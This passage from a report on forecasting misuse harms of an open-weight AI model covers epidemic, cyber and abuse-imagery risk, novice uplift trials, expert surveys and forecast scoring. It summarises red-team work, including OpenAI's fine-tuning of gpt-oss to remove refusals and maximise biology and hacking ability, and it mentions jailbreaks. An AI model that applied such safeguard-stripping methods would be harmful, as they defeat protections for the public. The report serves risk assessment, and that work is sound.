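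The larger survey is better evidence of independent opinion. Bridget Williams and colleagues questioned 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters who had not seen the model. The respondents' figures are about twice as high, perhaps partly because they include laboratory accidents.

But the respondents' answers about individual steps don't fit their overall forecast. Their central estimate was that 1 in 100,000 trained biologists would make a serious attempt in 2026, or 1.5 attempts in total. Combined with the survey's 11% success rate in the laboratory and Righetti's figures for the remaining steps, that gives a 2% chance of an epidemic from biologists alone. When asked directly for the chance of an epidemic from all causes connected with human action, the same respondents said 0.3%. People are evidently poor at judging rates as low as 1 in 100,000, so a forecaster who uses a survey should ask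 for the overall probability as well as the individual steps.

### Using both methods

For abusive imagery, victims' reports already provide a figure, and splitting the harm into steps would only add guesswork. For the cyber question, combining steps with weighting works best. The forecaster can take the damage per exploit from the exploit record and the number of exploits from tests of M, as in the forecast of 6% from 100 exploits, and then average that forecast with those from other classes.

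For the epidemic question, the forecast should start with the steps and use the historical record as a check. At 0.15% a year, the chance of 56 years without a deliberate epidemic is 92%, and even at 1% it is 57%. The record is therefore consistent with either rate, but it excludes the survey's highest attempt rates.

Righetti's AI figures assume no further safeguards, which suits an open-weight model. They compare a world that has such AI with a world that doesn't, though, so they overstate what M adds if a similar model is already available. They also leave out larger groups, states and thefts from laboratories, all of which the third test question includes. The forecaster has to estimate each of these routes separately and combine them as

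1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ),

if the routes are independent. With 1% a year for lone attackers and invented figures of 0.3% for larger groups and 0.1% for states, the total is 1.4%. Larger groups and states need attempt rates of their own, because a count of lone attackers is no guide to how often a government or a cult would try.

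## Adjusting for the model at hand and scoring the forecast

The forecasts so far come from the records of older technologies or from models of attackers in general. M's developer can also test M itself before release. A test might show that M is unusually good at explaining laboratory work. The forecaster should use that result to change only the step it concerns.

### Changing one step

Suppose a trial finds that M makes people without advanced training five times as likely to succeed in making a virus. Multiplying the whole forecast by five would raise Righetti's yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic from 0.15% to about 0.75%. But in his model trained biologists account for about 76% of the risk without AI, and the trial did not include them. If a share *f* of the risk comes from the people whom the evidence describes, and the evidence multiplies their success by *m*, the total risk is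 multiplied by

1 + *f*(*m* − 1).

With *f* = 0.24 and *m* = 5, the factor is 1.96, so the yearly chance rises to about 0.3%. Doubling the biologists' success instead would give a factor of 1.76, nearly as large, so the developer should test M with trained people as well as novices.

For the cyber question, tests of M mainly inform the estimate of how many working exploits there will be. If the tests suggest 200 exploits instead of 100, the five-year chance of a billion-dollar incident rises from 6% to about 12%. The estimate of damage per exploit stays at its historical value until there is evidence about that as well.

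When a step is already likely to succeed, multiplying its odds is safer than multiplying its probability. Doubling a 60% chance would give an impossible 120%, but doubling the odds, from 1.5 to 3, gives 75%.

### When a bottleneck disappears

A multiplier is no longer enough if M removes the bottleneck that kept the old rate low. Gene synthesis was the closest match for the epidemic question partly because its users, like M's, still had to do difficult laboratory work. If most untrained people could do that work with M's help, M's score for remaining bottlenecks would rise from 0 to 2, and its distance from gene synthesis from 3 to 5. Cryptography and earlier AI models would then be closer, at 4, but neither has a record of helping anyone make a virus, so no class would fit the question as a whole.

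The forecaster could still use the record of bioterrorism to estimate how many people will attempt an attack, but no longer how many would succeed.

It is best to decide beforehand what result would invalidate a reference class. Righetti's first AI threshold, the randomised laboratory trial of science graduates, could be used for this.

Some bottlenecks exist only because developers withhold information. For example, the makers of certain biological AI tools publish few details, partly to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test, developed with SecureBio, of whether coding agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. If an open model could do this reliably, forecasters could no longer rely on the withheld tools' harmless record.

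### OpenAI's worst-case tests

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested what attackers could turn gpt-oss-120b into before releasing it in August 2025. OpenAI trained copies of the model to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The tests assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

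The hostile version refused almost no requests and kept the model's general abilities. In biology, it scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's tests and lower on the rest. On a set of outside tests, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

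The extra training hardly helped with hacking. Every version scored below o3, and none of the models, including o3, could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked before the release whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level.

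OpenAI was judging its own product, but this is much better evidence than a count of refusals. OpenAI probably overestimated what gpt-oss added, because it did not give rival open models the same hostile training. But it also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss.

The results justify a marginal multiplier close to 1 for gpt-oss in August 2025, but not for M, because open models have since become far better at hacking. Wallace and colleagues warn that small steps can add up over a series of releases, so developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

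### A trial with 153 novices

Written tests can't show whether someone will succeed at laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) therefore gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

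The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups differed most on one of the core tasks, growing human cells, which 69% of those with models completed and 55% of those without. People with models also got further on average. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people with models than without.

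Few people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI models had doubled the odds of success, it would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues afterwards combined the data from all the tasks in a partial pooling model and estimated the benefit at a factor of about 1.4 for a typical task (95% range 0.74 to 2.62) and about 1.3 for the three core tasks together.

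With *m* = 1.3, the formula above raises Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 0.16%. Applying the same factor to the whole chain would give 0.2%. Even the smaller adjustment is rough, because the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a full project.

### How well people predicted the result

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the trial's results before they were known. Most expected the novices to do better than they did, and nearly everyone overestimated the models.

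| Group | Success forecast with internet only | Success forecast with models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. However, the groups were small, and this was only one trial.

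Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and reconsidered the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 (at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage). Their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The change was small for such a large surprise, but reasonable if most of the risk comes from people who don't need a model's help.

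The forecasters also estimated the risk of an outbreak if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain for novices would therefore roughly double the risk, as it does in Righetti's model under the formula above. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly coincidence, since the forecasters also counted laboratory accidents.

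### Later results from 2026

Results differ for work on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of biosecurity-relevant computer tasks, in which novices using language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices who had only the internet. This multiplier applies to the design and planning steps. Using it for the laboratory step would contradict the only large trial of that step.

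*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports Amazon's test of a planning step in all four weapon categories. People with limited scientific education wrote plans for attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Some used a model from the start, some used only public tools, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some instructions in the assisted plans were as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material benefit only for radiological weapons. These spread radioactive material and can't cause an epidemic, so the result is no reason to raise the forecast for the third test question. The study covered only one company's model, before its release, and nobody tried to carry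 out a plan.

The most important new evidence is a reanalysis of the laboratory trial. Many people had taken the trial's result as proof that novices lack *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that comes from experience. In November, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) compared the participants' conversations with models to their laboratory notebooks. It focused on a task whose first step, choosing pieces of DNA, can be done entirely on a computer.

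The original analysis recorded that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly. But many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the practical part was therefore as high as 41%, compared with 21% under the original coding.

If all 60 had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This is an upper estimate, because those who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But bad advice from the models evidently explains part of the disappointing result, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better.

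In October, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) had already argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience among SecureBio's scientists. Their argument is useful against overconfidence, but the low success rates in both groups of the trial show that basic skills still take time to learn.

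Models are also improving at reading experimental results, another part of the laboratory step. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw data. It reports gains from GPT-5.6 Sol to the newer GPT-6 Astra, along with remaining weaknesses. We won't know how much these gains would help a novice until somebody repeats the laboratory trial.

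### From mid-2025 models to M

The null result is still useful for forecasting harms from a model released in December 2026. It provides a baseline for novices without AI, which was previously a major point of disagreement. It is also a reason not to infer laboratory success from written tests, on which models were already beating many experts when the trial began. It also makes a very large effect in mid-2025 unlikely, because four successes among 77 people are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of at most about 13%, well below the 27% the median forecaster expected.

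But a true rate of 13% would be about double the rate without models, so the trial did not show that its models were useless. M is also much newer than those models. With a lag of four to ten months behind closed models, an open model from December 2026 would match closed models from February to August 2026. Those are 6 to 14 months newer than the models the novices used, and capabilities have risen quickly across releases.

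A multiplier of 1.3 on the novices' laboratory step is probably too low for M, so the forecaster should try a range. Multipliers from 1.3 to 5 give a yearly chance of an epidemic between 0.16% and 0.3%, if M helps only novices and doesn't change how many people try. Higher figures, such as the 1.05% in Righetti's AI scenario, require a larger improvement in skill, more attempts or help for trained biologists.

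Righetti, who helped run the trial, wrote about its lessons in a piece for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. He suggests repeating such trials about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between. He considers the trial's $1.9 million cost affordable, but four new frontier models came out while it was running.

He limits this proposal to releases that developers can at least partly reverse. If a trial reveals a danger in a hosted model, the developer can tighten its safeguards, but with an open model the result would come too late. M's developer should therefore finish the relevant trial before releasing the weights, or widen and raise the forecast range because the result is missing.

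### What specialists expect

Bridget Williams and colleagues ran the broadest survey of opinion on AI and epidemics. They asked respondents how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the survey.

| Condition | Median expert's forecast |
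|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, most respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The study reports that models had already done so. OpenAI's o3 reached that level in April 2025.

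Taken literally, the experts' forecast should have risen to 1.5% at once. But Parry and colleagues surveyed a similar group later that year, and the median for a similar event was still 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the groups and definitions differed somewhat. Still, forecasters should be wary of conditional forecasts like the 1.5%, because respondents who think an advance is distant may also assume that much else will have changed by the time it arrives.

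The last row of the table combines several policies, so closed weights alone can't be credited with bringing the risk almost back to where it started. Frontier models had to have closed weights and safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Major economies also had to make DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders.

Together these policies cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, but the combined figure doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the AI policies. If screening alone would have halved the risk, the AI policies cut the remainder by 36%, but they achieved almost nothing if screening alone would have cut the risk to 0.42%.

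Even a separate figure for the AI policies would not isolate the effect of closed weights, because the policies depend on each other. Safeguards against jailbreaks do little for an open model, and without them anyone could ask a hosted model for help, so closing the weights would also do little. There is no natural way to divide the combined effect between the two. The survey also concerned a rule for all frontier models, and keeping M closed would achieve less if rivals released similar ones. To measure the effect of releasing M's weights, a survey would have to collect two forecasts that differ only in whether those weights are public.

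A newer panel considered AI harm of every kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of whether AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it came, would happen by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives roughly a 16% to 18% chance of such an event by 2031.

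That figure is most useful as a check on a forecast for M, not as the forecast itself, because it covers closed models as well as open ones, and accidents as well as attacks. The panel's most common expectations were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, while deliberate weaponisation of AI was less common. Any epidemic covered by the third test question would also count as a major AI harm, so a five-year forecast of 30% for an epidemic caused with M alone would be hard to reconcile with the panel's view.

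### Scoring forecasts of rare events

The usual measure for a single forecast is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an epidemic a 1% chance each year and another gives it 0.1%. After a year without one, they score 0.0001 and 0.000001, which are both nearly perfect. By Bayes' rule, it would take about 250 quiet years to favour the lower forecast by 10 to 1.

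Nobody can wait that long, so forecasters should also predict indicators that will produce results within months:

| Test question | Indicator | Step it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive imagery | Number of add-on files for M that offenders share | Adapting the model |
| Cyber incident | Share of exploits made with M that attackers use | Turning an exploit into an attack |
| Cyber incident | Yearly losses reported to the FBI | General level of cybercrime |
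| Deliberate epidemic | Novices' success in new laboratory trials | Laboratory skill |
| Deliberate epidemic | Share of DNA suppliers that fail test orders | Materials |
| Deliberate epidemic | Terrorist groups' documented use of AI | Adoption by potential attackers |

Some of these forecasts already exist. Parry and colleagues' respondents, after learning the first result, expected 7% of people with models to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The median expert on the June panel expected that losses reported to the FBI would rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow, or $31 billion if it is rapid.

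The last indicator is the hardest to interpret. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram has built AI into its combat and everyday operations. This suggests that violent groups will adopt the technology, which is a reason to expect the first attempts at misuse soon after a release, but it is not evidence that such a group wants to start an epidemic.

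Before a result arrives, the forecaster should write down how it would change the main forecast. For example, a forecaster might give an outbreak a 0.2% chance and plan to raise that to 0.7% if a new trial finds a fivefold benefit, which they think is 10% likely. To be consistent, they must also plan to drop to about 0.14% if the trial finds less, because the average of the possible later forecasts, weighted by probability, has to equal the present one. People who react only to alarming results break this rule, and their forecasts drift upwards.

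Revising the forecast on fixed dates helps with this. A first review one month after M's release would catch misuse that begins quickly, as it did with Stable Diffusion, and reviews every six months would fit Righetti's schedule for trials. A comparable open release by another developer should also prompt a review, since it reduces M's marginal effect. The forecaster should keep and score every earlier version, so that a late correction can't hide a poor early forecast.

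### Testing the classes on frequent harms

Indicators can also show which reference class predicts best, and a year of data on frequent events can do this better than two centuries without an epidemic. Suppose one class implies that attackers will use 20% of the public exploits made with M within a year, which is close to the historical share for flaws with public code, and another implies 50%. If attackers use five of the first twenty, that result is about 12 times as likely under the first class as under the second.

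The forecaster can then multiply each class's weight in the cyber forecast by how well that class predicted the exploits, because a billion-dollar attack also involves using exploits. But a class's success in predicting abusive imagery is no reason to trust its forecast of epidemics, which involve different steps.

The same check works for forecasters. The fifteen respondents who best predicted the laboratory trial and related questions originally gave a large outbreak in 2028 a 0.18% chance, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. After seeing the trial's result, they lowered their estimate to 0.10%. Their record is a modest reason to prefer the lower figure, but predicting novices' laboratory work well is only weak evidence of good judgement about terrorists' motives.

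### An old survey and nine new predictions

The 2005 survey of weapons experts that Righetti cites shows what happens without such preparations. Senator Richard Lugar, then chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, collected estimates from 85 experts. His report put the combined chance of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack at up to 50% over five years and 70% over ten.

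The five-year forecast was 50%, so its Brier score would be 0.25 whatever happened, which is neither very good nor very bad. The ten-year forecast scores a respectable 0.09 if the 2007 chlorine attacks in Iraq count and a poor 0.49 if they don't, so its score depends more on the definition of an attack than on the quality of the forecast.

The respondents put the probability of a nuclear explosion within ten years at about 29% on average, and none occurred. This is only weak evidence that they exaggerated the risk, because that outcome was only about 1.4 times as likely under a sceptic's forecast of 3% as under theirs. If the survey had also asked about thefts of nuclear material or foiled plots, it might have been clear sooner who was right.

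The June panel had a similar problem with definitions. It gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the models had already been released.

On 15 October 2026, the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues. A pre-mortem assumes that something has gone wrong and works out how it could have happened. Casper and colleagues examine which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to an attack, describe two hypothetical cases, and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI may occur.

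Publishing predictions that can be proved wrong is an improvement on the warnings about GPT-2 or the poliovirus paper. But these predictions describe how the first attack will happen, so they are a poor test of how often attacks happen. A forecaster who wants to use them should add a separate probability that such an attack occurs by a given date, and name someone to decide what counts as "major".

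Each prediction also needs its own probability. If six of the nine come true, a forecaster who gave each one a 90% chance gets an average Brier score of 0.28, and a forecaster who gave each one 60% gets a better score of 0.23. All nine outcomes would come from a single event, so they would be much weaker evidence than outcomes from nine separate events.

The warning may also change what happens. Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, describes it as a call for companies to act now. If they do, and the attack never comes or takes another form, the predictions may have failed because companies acted on the warning.

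Forecasters can test the reference classes in the same way if they write down the rival predictions before any attack. The record of bioterrorism suggests that the first major attack will involve a trained insider or a toxin. The record of software exploits suggests an attack through a known flaw that many organisations have not yet patched. If a novice instead carries out the first major attack, using an open model to make a contagious virus, the record of failed attempts will have been a bad guide.
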